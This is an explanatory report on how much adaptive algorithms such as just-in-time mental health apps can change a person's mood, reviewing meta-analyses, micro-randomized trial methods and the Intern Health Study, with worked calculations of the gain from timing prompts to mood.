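# How far adaptive algorithms can steer one person's mental state

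## How an algorithm can act on a person's mood, and how the effect is measured

Phones and watches can sense signs of a person's state, respond to them and check the effect. *Implementing a Smartphone and Wearable-Based Stress Management Intervention* (Faasse, de Vos and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple example, a stress app for women with coronary artery spasms, a heart condition whose symptoms stress can trigger. Every 15 minutes, a wristband times the gaps between heartbeats for 30 seconds. Those gaps vary less under stress, so the app computes their variation (heart rate variability) and compares it with the wearer's own recent readings. If the result suggests unusually high stress for that person, the phone offers a breathing exercise in which she inhales, holds, exhales and holds again for four seconds each. The next reading shows whether her heart rate variability has recovered.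 If it has not, the app applies the same rule again.

A closed loop is a system that senses a state, acts on it, senses the result and adjusts its next action. How far can such a loop move one person's mood, up or down, and for how long? Most of the careful measurement comes from health research, where support that changes with the user's current state is called a just-in-time adaptive intervention, or adaptive intervention for short. A social media feed is also a closed loop if it picks the next post based on the user's last reaction, and so is a chatbot if it adjusts its tone to the user's last message.

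The loop has four parts: a sensor, an estimate of the state, a decision rule and an action. Each can limit the whole.

Wrist devices detect stress less accurately during vigorous movement, according to *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health*. In the pilot described in *Feasibility and Acceptability of a Mindfulness App Intervention for Healthcare Worker Families*, smartwatch pulse data were so patchy that the researchers could not compute heart rate variability. Even a clean signal can give a wrong estimate of a person's state, because a heartbeat is only a proxy for a feeling. Schwerdtfeger, Tatschl and Rominger (2025), in *Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress*, note that short drops in variability can accompany good moods as well as bad ones. The alternative to passive sensing is a momentary survey,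 a few questions answered on the phone during the day. It measures the feeling more directly but, unlike passive sensing, requires some patience from the user.

The decision rule, which turns the estimate into a choice, is often the part with the least evidence. Van Genugten, Thong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health*, found only five such systems in a search that ran to August 2023. Their developers mostly took the content from established therapy, but had little evidence for their rules about when to send it. The moment of greatest need may also be a bad time to interrupt, such as when the user is driving or arguing.

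The action then has to reach the person. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) reports that in a pilot of HeartSteps, an app that suggests short walks, about one suggestion a day went unseen because the phone was in a bag or a coat pocket. Such losses multiply. If a loop detects six in ten stressful episodes, and the user sees seven in ten notifications and does half of the exercises they suggest, the user does an exercise in about one episode in five (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21).

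### Moods, symptoms and time scales

"Mood" in this research covers several quantities. Momentary mood is how good or bad a person feels right now, and a single question can measure it. *Personalizing digital mental health* (Figueroa, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a text-message program that uses the question "What is your mood right now from 1 to 9?" Stress is closer to a feeling of strain or lost control. Schwerdtfeger and colleagues measure it with four questions, such as whether the person feels on top of things. Depressive symptoms are a wider set that includes low mood, loss of interest, poor sleep and tiredness. The usual measure is the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire about the past two weeks, scored from 0 to 27. Wellbeing is broader still and includes satisfaction with life and the ability to do ordinary things.

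The choice among these is partly practical. In *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns*, NeCamp, Sen and colleagues (2020) asked one mood question a day because busy young doctors might have stopped answering a longer questionnaire.

These measures also cover different time spans. A momentary effect is a change minutes to days after one action. A lasting effect is a change weeks or months later, usually measured with a symptom questionnaire. Faasse and colleagues measured over both spans, taking heart readings before, during and just after each exercise and giving questionnaires about the past month at the end of four weeks. A momentary effect does not always lead to a lasting one, and Qian, Walton and colleagues give several reasons. The momentary effect may be too weak to matter, the designers may have been wrong about how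 one change leads to another, or people may compensate, as when someone who walks after a prompt walks less for the rest of the day. In the case of mood, a breathing exercise can calm someone for ten minutes without changing the cause of the stress.

Differences among people also need to be distinguished from changes within one person. People who sleep badly may be gloomier on average than people who sleep well, but we can infer little from that about whether a particular person's mood drops after a short night. Only the second fact is useful to a loop. A measure can be good at detecting differences among people but mediocre at detecting changes within one person. On a scale from 0 to 1, the stress questions in the first of Schwerdtfeger and colleagues' two studies had a reliability of 0.98 for telling people apart and 0.68 for tracking changes within a person.

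Two things can be reliably linked within one person without one causing the other. *Realizing the potential of mobile interventions for education* gives the example of students who are more aroused when they use several media at once. Arousal might lead them to use several media, or planning to do something fun might cause the arousal, and only an experiment can show which.

### Effect sizes and comparison groups

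Trials use different questionnaires, so researchers put their results on a common scale by dividing the difference between two groups by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread:

effect size = (mean of group A − mean of group B) / SD

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' means divided by their pooled standard deviation. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* defines Hedges' g as d multiplied by 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of participants. This correction lowers d by about 4 percent in a trial of 20 people and by about 0.4 percent in a trial of 200.

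In the text-message program, mood ratings had a standard deviation (SD) of 1.92 points, and depression scores at the start had an SD of 5.71. If a message raised mood by 0.2 points on the nine-point scale, the effect size would be 0.2/1.92, or about 0.10. If depression scores ended up 2 points lower with an app than without it, the effect size would be 2/5.71, or 0.35. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.35 means that the average app user has a lower depression score than about 64 percent of the comparison group, compared with 50 percent if the app had no effect.

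An effect size can mislead in two ways when the question is how far one person's mood can move. First, if the denominator is the SD across everyone's ratings, it combines differences between people with each person's own ups and downs. If each source contributes half of the variance, the SD within a person is only 1.36 points, and the same 0.2-point lift becomes an effect size of 0.15. Second, an effect size is an average. A value of 0.3 could mean that everyone improves by 0.3 SD, or that three people in ten improve by a full SD and the rest don't improve at all.

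An effect size depends as much on what the comparison group receives as on how it is calculated. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel et al., 2024) pooled 333 trials and found an average effect of 0.95 against a waiting list and 0.63 against usual care. Patients in therapy improved about equally in both sets of trials, while people on waiting lists improved by 0.37 SD and people in usual care by 0.64 SD, so the gap seems to come from the comparison groups. One suggested reason is that people on waiting lists put off making changes because they know help is coming.

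If an app's users improve by 5 points (0.88 SD) on the depression scale above, the same improvement would give an effect of 0.51 compared with a typical waiting list and 0.24 compared with typical usual care.

An active control gives the comparison group some other plausible activity. In app trials this is often a digital placebo, which looks like the real product but lacks its supposed active ingredient. Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues (2026), in *Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms*, sort these placebos by whether designers replace the ingredient with neutral material such as general health information, remove it, swap it for an unrelated exercise, or weaken it. Across 30 trials, people who got a digital placebo improved by 0.44 SD. Some of that improvement would have happened anyway, since people tend to join trials when they feel worse than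 usual. The rest presumably comes from attention, hope and the habit of checking in with an app. Using an active control subtracts the whole improvement from the reported effect.

Trials with active controls tend to report the smallest effects, as an earlier review cited in *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* found. In *Social-Media-Based Mental Health Interventions*, however, trials with waiting lists did not show larger effects, perhaps because people who sign up through an online advertisement find other help online while they wait. Active controls are also fairly rare. Ten of the 34 pooled effects in *Mobile phone-based interventions for mental health* came from comparisons with some kind of active control.

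Comparisons with a waiting list and with an active control are both useful for judging how far software can steer a person. The waiting-list comparison includes the effects of attention and hope, which are part of what a product does to its user. The comparison with an active control better shows what the specific technique adds.

### Randomizing the same person many times

An ordinary randomized trial assigns each participant to a group once, at the start, and compares the groups at the end. Researchers can use it to learn whether a whole app works, but not which of several hundred prompts helped or what state of mind the user was in at the time. They can split the results by characteristics recorded before the trial, such as sex or a history of depression. Splitting them by mood in week ten is unreliable because the app may have changed who is in a low mood by then, so the low-mood users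 in the two groups may no longer be comparable.

The micro-randomized trial gets around this by randomizing each participant again at every decision point, meaning every moment when the software could act. HeartSteps had five decision points a day for 42 days, or 210 per person. At each one the software drew at random: a walking suggestion with probability 0.3, a suggestion to stand up and move briefly with probability 0.3, and nothing with probability 0.4. A wristband then counted steps for 30 minutes. The draw comes after the software has recorded the user's situation, so among all the moments of a given kind, rainy ones or low-mood ones, chance alone decides which get a prompt. The difference in what follows is the effect of the prompt in that situation. In symbols, for decision point t and state s:

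β(t, s) = E[ Y(prompt at t) − Y(no prompt at t) | state = s, user available ]

Here Y is the outcome shortly afterwards, and E is the average over people and over everything that happened to them before t. "Available" excludes moments when a prompt would be unsafe. HeartSteps sent no prompts to people who seemed to be driving, so its data can't be used to estimate the effect of prompting drivers.

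With this design, researchers can see whether an action works better in one state than another and whether its effect wears off over the weeks. The measured effect depends on the schedule, though. A prompt every other day may help, but the same prompt four times a day may irritate people until they ignore it, and β then falls towards zero.

The design's main weakness is that the standard analysis covers outcomes only minutes or days after each prompt, and researchers have mostly relied on theory to assume that lasting benefits follow. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (Qian, 2025) extends the method to an outcome at the end of the study, and one of its examples shows how frequent prompting can reduce the benefit of each prompt. If each prompt adds β to the final outcome, each pair of back-to-back prompts subtracts α, and the software sends prompts with probability p, then one more prompt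 adds β − 2αp on average, because it can form a pair with the prompt before it and another with the prompt after it. With β = 1 and α = 0.5, an extra prompt adds 0.8 when p is 0.2, 0.4 when p is 0.6, and nothing when the software prompts at every opportunity.

### What adapting adds, and what the loop is for

An adaptive app can help people even if adapting adds nothing, because its messages might be useful whenever they arrive. The effect of the content is the difference in outcomes between getting the messages and not getting them. The gain from adapting is the extra benefit of acting on the sensed state, compared with the best policy that ignores it. This gain can be large only if the same action has quite different effects in different states.

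The full trial behind the text-message program separates the effect of the messages from the effect of adapting them. It has three groups, which receive messages chosen by a learning algorithm, messages chosen at random, or no advice. All three rate their mood daily. Comparing the random group with the no-advice group measures the effect of the content. Comparing the adaptive group with the random group comes close to measuring the gain from adapting, but can overstate it, because if one type of message is best for everybody at all times, the algorithm will find it and beat random choice without using anyone's state. Schwerdtfeger and colleagues isolate timing more directly by giving the same one-minute exercise after either a drop in heart rate variability or a random prompt.

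All of these designs are meant to make the user feel better, but a loop improves whatever number its designers use as Y. There are three broad possibilities for Y.

An algorithm's designers may aim to raise a person's wellbeing, as in health apps. They could also aim to lower it, using the same sensors to find vulnerable moments and the decision rule to pick the most hurtful message. Health researchers have no reason to build such a system, so evidence about how far an algorithm can lower wellbeing is mostly indirect. Researchers also can't assume that the harm would be as large as the benefit, since people may mute or delete an app that makes them miserable.

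Designers may also optimize for something other than mood and change mood as a side effect. The usual target is engagement, such as time spent, messages, clicks or return visits. Health researchers pursue engagement too. *Optimizing Engagement with Digital Mental Health Resources* describes a plan to randomize visitors at two points where they tend to leave a mental health screening website, to learn what keeps them there. SARA, an app that collects data on young people's substance use, sometimes shows a meme or an animated image after users finish a survey, to make them more likely to complete the next day's survey. The effect on mood depends on how mood and engagement are related in the users. Pursuing engagement will tend to cheer people up if they stay longer when they are cheerful, but it can unintentionally worsen their mood if loneliness or anger keeps them there. Detecting this requires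 asking users how they feel as well as recording their clicks.

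## What the pooled trials of adaptive mental health apps found

Mental health apps that offer support at moments during the day leave their users slightly better off, on average, than people in comparison groups, but only some of these apps adapt to the user's state. *Effectiveness of just-in-time adaptive interventions* (von Lützow, Neuendorf and Scherr, 2025) pooled 23 trials with 2,563 adults and found an effect size of 0.15. About half of the apps used cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The programs lasted from one week to six months, averaging six and a half weeks.

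The table gives the main results. "Certainty" is the researchers' own grade on a standard four-step scale from very low to high.

| Outcome | Trials | People | Effect size (95% confidence interval) | Compared with | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes, end of program | 22 | 2,045 | 0.15 (0.05 to 0.26) | Control group | Low |
| Symptoms of depression or anxiety | 13 | 1,449 | 0.21 (0.10 to 0.31) | Control group | Moderate |
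| Positive wellbeing | 8 | 582 | 0.03 (−0.19 to 0.25) | Control group | Very low |
| All outcomes, 1 to 6 months later | 9 | 980 | 0.65 (0.29 to 1.01) | Same people before the program | Moderate |

An effect of 0.15 is small. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen app user will be better off than a randomly chosen member of a comparison group about 54 percent of the time (confidence interval 51 to 57 percent), compared with 50 percent if the app did nothing. On the 27-point PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, 0.15 is a difference of about 0.9 points, using the standard deviation of 5.71 points from the text-message program. The effect on symptoms alone corresponds to 56 percent, or 1.2 points.

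The result for positive wellbeing is only weak evidence that apps can relieve distress but can't make people happier. The difference between the symptom and wellbeing results could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15), and at least four of the eight wellbeing trials tested apps with another main purpose: helping cancer patients take their medication, coaching people with fatty liver disease, reducing procrastination and encouraging exercise. *Positive changes in daily life* pools studies of apps that do aim at positive feelings, and its results are only a little better. The effect on wellbeing was 0.10 across nine studies, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.27. The effect on positive mood was 0.29 across six studies, with an interval that just touches zero.

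Von Lützow and colleagues also conclude that the choice of control group significantly influences the effect, but their direct comparison of the four types of control group found no significant difference (p = 0.80). The effect was statistically significant only against alternative interventions, where it was 0.16. That group also had the most trials, nine, and so the best chance of reaching significance.

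### The follow-up problem

In the meta-analysis, the pooled effect was 0.92 one month after the program and 0.45 at three to six months. An effect of 0.92 would make these apps about as effective as psychotherapy when compared with a waiting list. It would also mean that the benefit grew about sixfold after people stopped using the app.

As the note under the chart of follow-up results explains, these figures compare the app group with its own scores at the start, without subtracting the change in the control group. They therefore include the effects of natural recovery, other treatment and anything else that makes people feel better over a few months. Three of the four trials behind the one-month figure recruited people with anxiety problems, who had room to improve.

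Some of the article's other figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the change the apps caused. It reports end-of-program effects of 0.35 for programs shorter than six weeks and 0.41 for longer ones. These two groups include nearly all the trials, so their effects would average about 0.15 if they were comparisons with control groups. Both are much higher, so they too must measure change from the start. If app users improved by about 0.38 SD and ended up 0.15 SD ahead of the control groups, the control groups must have improved by about 0.23 SD. The apps would then have caused about 40 percent of their users' improvement. The same share of the three-to-six-month figure would be 0.18.

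Users of other apps show similarly large before-and-after improvements. *Smartphone apps for depression and anxiety* reports an average improvement of 0.62 SD among users of ordinary apps, or 0.52 SD after correcting for unpublished studies. Users of the digital placebos that Hosono and colleagues studied improved by 0.44 SD. The improvement of 0.45 SD some months after using an adaptive app is therefore about the same as the improvement among users of a sham app.

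The same figures are weak evidence for two further claims, that the benefit fades and that short programs have longer-lasting effects than long ones. The drop from 0.92 to 0.45 compares different trials and is not significant. The estimates are 0.71 for six short programs and 0.52 for three long ones, but the interval for the short programs, 0.18 to 1.24, contains the whole interval for the long ones. The researchers graded the certainty of the overall follow-up result as moderate, a step above the randomized comparison at the end of the program. The randomized comparison should rank higher as evidence of what the apps cause.

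A fair test of lasting effects needs a control group that goes without the app until the last questionnaire. This is difficult with a waiting list, because people on it usually get the app once the treatment group finishes the program.

### How many of the apps adapt

Von Lützow and colleagues coded only 8 of the 23 apps as adaptive. The other 15 reached people during daily life but used simpler triggers, such as fixed times of day. The researchers report no separate effect for the eight adaptive apps.

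The review also does not count the apps that used passive sensing. To qualify, an app needed a momentary survey but no sensor. The most adaptive app in the set, by the researchers' description, is Mika, which aims to reduce distress in people with cancer. Its algorithms choose when to offer support based on the symptoms users report and how they use the app. The trial compared Mika with a waiting list, so it measured the combined effect of the CBT content, attention, symptom tracking and timing. Another of the eight apps coaches users in acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to make room for unpleasant feelings while acting on their values. It tailors the choice of skill to the moment, and its trial compared it with an alternative intervention, which is a stricter test than a waiting list.

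An adaptive rule can be simple. One of the five apps in the review by van Genugten and colleagues is designed to interrupt rumination, the repetitive brooding common in depression. Five times a day it asks whether anything stressful has happened in the past three hours. If so, it asks whether the event set off rumination and what kind of event it was, and checks that the user isn't busy with something like driving. It sends an exercise matched to the type of event only after these checks. An app for people with bulimia can work without asking any questions, because an algorithm checks readings taken every five minutes by a glucose sensor for signs of fasting or binge eating. None of these five apps is among the 23 trials, so the two reviews have no app in common even though they supposedly cover the same technology, which suggests that researchers define it loosely.

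Adaptive mental health interventions for young people also rely mostly on self-report. Guan (2026), in *Toward Participatory Precision Health With Co-Designed Recommendations*, reviewed 61 adaptive interventions for people aged 10 to 25, of which 23 concerned mental health. Fifteen of the 23 adapted to moods that users reported. Four used location, two used data on phone use and one used skin conductance, a sign of arousal, so at most seven used passive data. The decision rule was typically a threshold, such as a stress rating above a set level.

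The results were mixed, and the trials differed too much for Guan to pool them. One randomized trial found less depression, anxiety and stress. Another, with about 50 people, found an effect size of 0.61 on anxiety and an uncertain 0.50 on depression. A suicide prevention trial found no significant difference in suicidal thoughts or attempts. Every study had at least one methodological weakness. One that is hard to avoid is that people with an adaptive app often get more personal messages and feedback than the control group, so a benefit might come from the extra attention.

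### Comparison with ordinary apps

If adapting helped a great deal, adaptive apps should clearly outperform ordinary ones. Linardon, Torous and colleagues, in *Current evidence on the efficacy of mental health smartphone apps*, pooled 176 randomized trials and found effects of 0.28 on depression and 0.26 on anxiety. They estimate that for every 11 or 12 people who use an app, one more benefits than would have without it. These effects held up at different follow-ups and were measured against control groups, so they are better evidence of a lasting effect than the figures of 0.92 and 0.45.

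Ordinary apps therefore do at least as well as the partly adaptive set, whose effect on symptoms was 0.21. If ordinary apps achieve 0.26 and adapting adds 0.10, adaptive apps should reach 0.36, above the top of the interval for symptoms (0.31). But this reasoning depends on the two sets of trials being otherwise alike, and on most of the apps in the "adaptive" set adapting.

Control groups probably explain little of the gap. In *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses*, Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues analyzed 169 app trials with 167 comparison groups, 62 percent of which were on a waiting list, in usual care or received no intervention. The share in the 23 trials is 61 percent, although more of those people were in usual care, which is the harder comparison.

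The apps' purposes matter more. Linardon and colleagues included only trials that set out to treat depression or anxiety, whereas the smaller set includes apps for people with insomnia, surgery patients and other groups. Apps designed for other purposes may show no effect on depression or anxiety. *Effectiveness of Ecological Momentary Interventions*, a review of phone-based support for people with rheumatic diseases, found no significant effect on either, but three of its five interventions aimed at physical activity and one at pain.

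The estimate for ordinary apps may also be too high. Kulke, Fuhrmann and colleagues (2025) pooled 72 trials of apps used without any other treatment and found signs that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. *Standalone mental health apps improve symptoms* summarizes that work and reports that, after correction, the effects on depression and anxiety became small, while the effect on sleep stayed the same.

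Some differences among ordinary apps are relevant to the sensing half of a closed loop. Linardon and colleagues found larger effects on anxiety in apps that monitor mood, and larger effects on depression in apps with chatbots. This could mean that sensing helps, or that better-funded developers include more features. Kraiss and colleagues found that each additional therapeutic technique in an app was associated with about 0.03 more improvement in depression. At that rate, five extra techniques would match the whole effect of the partly adaptive apps, but nobody randomized the number of techniques either.

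In the 176 trials, final scores varied slightly less among app users than in the control groups. If an app helped some people a great deal and others not at all, regardless of how they would have done without it, scores should vary more among app users. The smaller variation suggests either that people benefit by similar amounts or that those who would have done worst benefit most. The second possibility would leave some room for targeting.

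### Dropout and use

Many participants drop out of these trials, which matters because an app has no effect on someone who stops using it. In the trials that Kraiss and colleagues analyzed, 28.0 percent of people in app groups and 23.7 percent in comparison groups dropped out by the end of the program. *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* reports similar dropout across 41 chatbot trials, at 18 percent in short studies and 27 percent in long ones, with more people leaving the chatbot groups than the control groups.

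Unequal dropout can make a useless app look helpful. Suppose an app has no effect, and dropouts in both groups would have scored one SD worse than people who stayed. If researchers compare only those who stayed, the dropout rates above produce a false benefit of 0.280 − 0.237 = 0.043 SD. The error is much larger if people leave the two groups for different reasons. If app users who leave are half an SD worse off than those who stay, while people who leave the waiting list are half an SD better off because they have recovered, the false benefit is 0.5 × 0.280 + 0.5 × 0.237 = 0.26 SD, which is more than the pooled effect of 0.15. In two-thirds of the trials, researchers analyzed everyone they had randomized, which reduces the problem but still requires them to estimate the missing scores.

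Low use has the opposite effect, because it makes the average understate how much an app helps those who use it. Von Lützow and colleagues had concerns about departures from the planned program, mostly poor adherence, in 19 of the 23 trials. If half of the people in an app group barely used it and gained nothing, an average effect of 0.15 would mean an effect of 0.30 among the rest. A product that people open many times a day for other reasons wouldn't have this problem.

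Two of the three trials with high dropout were among the eight adaptive ones. One of those two, which tested an app for social anxiety, was also the outlier that the researchers removed to check their result. Removing it raised the pooled effect from 0.15 to 0.16, so this app did worse than average.

### Are current apps poor versions of the idea?

Von Lützow and colleagues write that their modest results reflect current apps rather than what better-designed ones could do. *Effective trialing of digital interventions in daily life* argues more specifically that developers need to know which changes within a person cause symptoms before they can choose good moments to intervene. It warns that badly timed support might set off the processes it is supposed to prevent.

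The reply is right that most of the 23 apps didn't adapt, and van Genugten and colleagues found that developers hardly used passive monitoring. They also cite a meta-analysis in which adaptive programs for goals such as losing weight and quitting smoking had moderate to large effects, even compared with non-adaptive treatment. So adapting may well help where the behavior is easy to detect and the right response is clear.

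It is harder to show that better sensing would improve the results for mood. *Using a complexity science approach* (2023) pools 21 effects of adaptive programs on health behavior and reports an average effect of 0.77, with no difference between passive sensing and self-report. All of its studies measured change from before to after, so the average has the same flaw as the follow-up figures, and the comparison of sensing types is weak evidence for or against better sensing.

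The pooled effect of 0.15 also limits how well the eight adaptive apps can have done. If the other 14 apps in the main analysis had no effect and every trial counted equally, the eight would have averaged about 0.41 (0.15 × 22/8). With trials of this size, roughly half of the variation among results would then reflect real differences rather than chance. The observed share was 20 percent, which makes such a sharp split less likely, although 22 small trials can't measure that share precisely. The 0.41 would also be the combined effect of the apps' content and their adapting.

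A conventional trial that isolates the gain from adapting would need about 3,100 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.10 SD. That is more people than all 23 trials enrolled together. Trials that randomize each person many times need far fewer people, at least for detecting momentary effects. *Addressing mental health with daily-life ecological momentary interventions (ALERT)* (2026) used this design with people at increased risk of mental disorders. Its results suggest that brief exercises in accepting one's feelings may help most when distress is high. An app that can detect high distress could offer the exercises only then.

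## Phone prompts matched to mood in the Intern Health Study

The Intern Health Study has enough data to estimate how much more an app helps if it sends support only when someone feels bad. Every year it recruits American doctors who are about to start their internship, the first year of hospital training, when depression is several times more common than in the general population. In the 2018 trial, NeCamp and colleagues sent notifications to 1,565 interns for 26 weeks. About half had already had an episode of depression.

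Each week, software assigned each intern with equal probability to prompts about mood, prompts about physical activity, prompts about sleep, or no prompts. In a week with prompts, the software randomly decided each day whether to send one, so interns received an average of 3.5 in those weeks. The prompts arrived at 3 p.m. Some were tips, such as a suggestion to enjoy a favorite meal, and others summarized the intern's own data. In the evening, the app asked interns to rate their mood from 1 to 10. *Using machine learning with intensive longitudinal data to predict depression* gives the question as "how was your mood today?" A Fitbit wristband recorded steps and sleep.

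To find out when prompts help, the researchers fitted a regression with an interaction term:

E[Y | X, M, Z] = a₀X + a₁M + b₀Z + b₁ZM

Y is the intern's average mood this week and M is last week's average. Z is 1 in a week with prompts and 0 in a week without. X stands for other facts known before the draw, which reduce the noise. Subtracting the prediction for Z = 0 from the prediction for Z = 1 leaves the effect of a week of prompts:

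T(M) = b₀ + b₁M

The interaction coefficient b₁ is how much the prompts' effect changes for each extra point of mood the week before. If it were zero, the previous week's mood would not help in deciding when to send prompts. The estimate was −0.052, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.081 to −0.023. The published effects imply that b₀ is about 0.346.

Interns will probably feel better after a terrible week whatever the phone does, but the weekly randomization keeps this rebound out of T(M).

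### Effects after good and bad weeks

Prompts helped after bad weeks but did harm after good ones. For each line, the table shows the estimates at the two points the researchers chose as examples.

| Outcome | Type of prompt | Previous week's daily average | Effect on this week's daily average | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | Any | 3 | +0.19 points | 0.14 |
| Mood | Any | 9 | −0.12 points | −0.08 |
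| Steps | Activity | 5,625 | +165 steps | 0.05 |
| Steps | Activity | 12,100 | −60 steps | −0.02 |
| Sleep | Sleep | 5 hours | +8 minutes | 0.11 |
| Sleep | Sleep | 8 hours | −5 minutes | −0.07 |

A rise of 0.19 in the weekly average is the same as rating one day 1.3 points higher. Other micro-randomized trials, including one of HeartSteps, found effect sizes of 0.07 to 0.2, so these prompts were not unusually weak.

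Weekly mood averaged 7.21, with a standard deviation of 1.43. If it followed a bell curve, only about one week in 600 would have a mood as low as 3, where the prompts' benefits are largest, while one in ten would have a mood of 9 or higher, where the prompts do harm.

This explains why the average effect on mood was slightly negative. NeCamp's *Developing mHealth Interventions to Improve Mood, Activity, and Sleep for Medical Interns* reports an effect of −0.029 points for prompts of any kind (p = 0.003) and −0.023 for mood prompts alone (p = 0.15). Activity prompts added about 123 steps a day, and sleep prompts added about 2 minutes of sleep (p ≈ 0.07 for both).

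Later analyses of the same data make the average harm from mood prompts look less certain. *Incorporating Auxiliary Variables to Improve the Efficiency of Time-Varying Treatment Effect Estimation* (Shi, Wu and Dempsey, 2023) reports an average mood of 7.14 in weeks with prompts and 7.16 in weeks without, and no significant effect of mood prompts. *A Meta-Learning Method for Estimation of Causal Excursion Effects* (2023) used a more precise method and found a significant effect of −0.017. But interns entered no mood ratings in 31.3 percent of the weeks, and the effect was no longer significant when the analysis used only the observed ratings instead of filling in the missing ones. The evidence for the interaction is stronger, since NeCamp and colleagues found that the results for mood and sleep held up under other ways of filling in missing data, although the result for steps did not.

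The prompts had no detectable lasting effect on mental health. Before the internship began, the researchers randomly chose about a quarter of some 2,100 interns to receive no prompts all year, and everyone filled in the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire every three months. If nobody dropped out, a comparison of this size would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 SD, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Both groups had the app's charts of their mood, steps and sleep, so the comparison measures only what the prompts added.

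### Why prompts might harm people who feel well

NeCamp and colleagues suggest that advice on how to improve may frustrate someone who already feels good or sleeps enough. Some messages may also have been discouraging in themselves. In one, interns read that the average intern's mood falls by 7.5 percent after the year begins.

Another possibility is that prompts change the ratings more than the feelings. A message about mood might lead people to think harder about their answer and avoid extreme scores, which would raise low ratings and lower high ones. Two findings count against this as a full explanation. Activity and sleep prompts had almost the same effect on mood ratings as mood prompts (slopes of −0.050 and −0.053, compared with −0.051), although they give people less reason to reconsider their mood. A similar pattern appeared in sleep, which the wristband measured.

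However, the evidence of harm is weaker for the sensed outcomes, steps and sleep. When the researchers allowed the effect to follow a curve instead of a straight line, it was close to zero after good weeks rather than negative. The evidence that prompts do harm after good weeks therefore comes mostly from self-reported mood.

### Calculating the gain from adapting

To calculate the gain from adapting, suppose the only choice each week is whether to send prompts, and let T(S) be their effect in state S. The best adaptive rule sends them whenever T(S) is positive, so its average benefit is E[max(0, T(S))]. A rule that ignores the state must either always send or never send. Always sending yields E[T(S)] and never sending yields zero, so the better of the two yields max(0, E[T(S)]). The gain is the difference between the adaptive rule's benefit and this one:

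gain = E[max(0, T(S))] − max(0, E[T(S)])

In the 2018 trial the state is last week's mood, and T = 0.346 − 0.052M. If M follows a bell curve with a mean of 7.21 and an SD of 1.43, T follows one too:

- mean of T: μ = 0.346 − 0.052 × 7.21 = −0.029
- SD of T: σ = 0.052 × 1.43 = 0.074

The mean matches the average effect in NeCamp's slides. Because it is negative, the best rule that ignores mood is never to send anything, and the second term of the formula is zero. For a bell curve, the first term is

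E[max(0, T)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the share of the curve below a given point. Here μ/σ is −0.39, so the result is −0.029 × 0.349 + 0.074 × 0.370 = 0.017 points, or 0.012 SD. Over 26 weeks, that is equivalent to rating three days out of 182 one point higher.

The same line gives the average effect of other rules for sending prompts. NeCamp and colleagues recommend sending them only when the previous week's mood was below 7. The line crosses zero at about 6.65, but the difference hardly matters.

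| Rule | Share of weeks with prompts | Average effect on weekly mood |
|---|---|---|
| Always send | 100% | −0.029 |
| Send at random, as in the trial | 75% | −0.022 |
| Never send | 0% | 0 |
| Send if last week's mood was below 7 | 44% | +0.017 |
| Send if last week's mood was below 6.65 | 35% | +0.017 |

The best adaptive rule gains 0.046 points over always sending prompts, but never sending any would achieve most of that gain. *RoME* (2023) replayed the trial's data with several learning algorithms and compared their results with the original random schedule. That schedule is easy to beat on mood, since never sending prompts would improve on it by 0.022 points.

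Adapting activity prompts gains even less. The recommended rule is to send them when the previous week's average was below 10,614 steps a day. Three-quarters of weeks averaged below 10,050, so prompts would go out most weeks under this rule anyway.

### Which assumptions matter

The figure of 0.017 is uncertain even if the formula is right. Keeping the average effect at −0.029 and moving the slope to either end of its confidence interval gives gains from 0.003 to 0.033 points. The estimate is also slightly optimistic because the rule is applied to the same data used to derive it.

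The bell curve is only an approximation. Half of all weekly averages fell between 6.50 and 8.00, a narrower range than a bell curve with this SD would give (6.25 to 8.17), so the real distribution has more weeks near the middle and some very far from it. But no distribution of T with this mean and SD could raise the gain much, because E[max(0, T)] is at most (μ + √(μ² + σ²))/2, which is 0.025 points.

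The assumption that a prompt's effect changes in a straight line with the previous week's mood matters more. If prompts helped more after very bad weeks than the line implies, the gain would be larger. If prompts had no effect after good weeks, rather than a harmful one, always sending them would work as well as the adaptive rule, so the gain would be zero. This second case is unlikely for mood, because the average effect of prompts was negative.

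These prompts had weak content. Stronger content could increase the gain from adapting, but only if its effect varied more between states. Doubling the effect in every state, including the harmful effects, would double the gain to 0.035 points. Adding 0.13 points to the effect in every state would raise the average effect to +0.10 points but reduce the gain from adapting to 0.003, because there would be few weeks when it was better to send no prompts.

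Given the observed spread in effects (σ), adapting prompts to mood helps most when the average effect is zero, and even then it adds only 0.4σ, or 0.030 points. Adapting would add 0.2 SD only if a prompt's effect changed by about 0.5 points for each point of mood, ten times the slope in the trial.

Choosing among the three types of prompt would help a little. Sleep prompts had the best estimated effect on mood at both ends of the scale (+0.23 after a week averaging 3 and −0.09 after a week averaging 9). An app that sent only sleep prompts would gain about 0.028 points by timing them according to mood. But because sleep prompts were the best type in every state, the app wouldn't need to measure mood to choose them.

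The formula also leaves out several things that could raise the figure. A loop could use information besides last week's mood, such as work schedules, which the trial didn't measure reliably, and it could learn which interns respond best. If half of each week's benefit carried over to the next, the steady gain would double to about 0.035 points.

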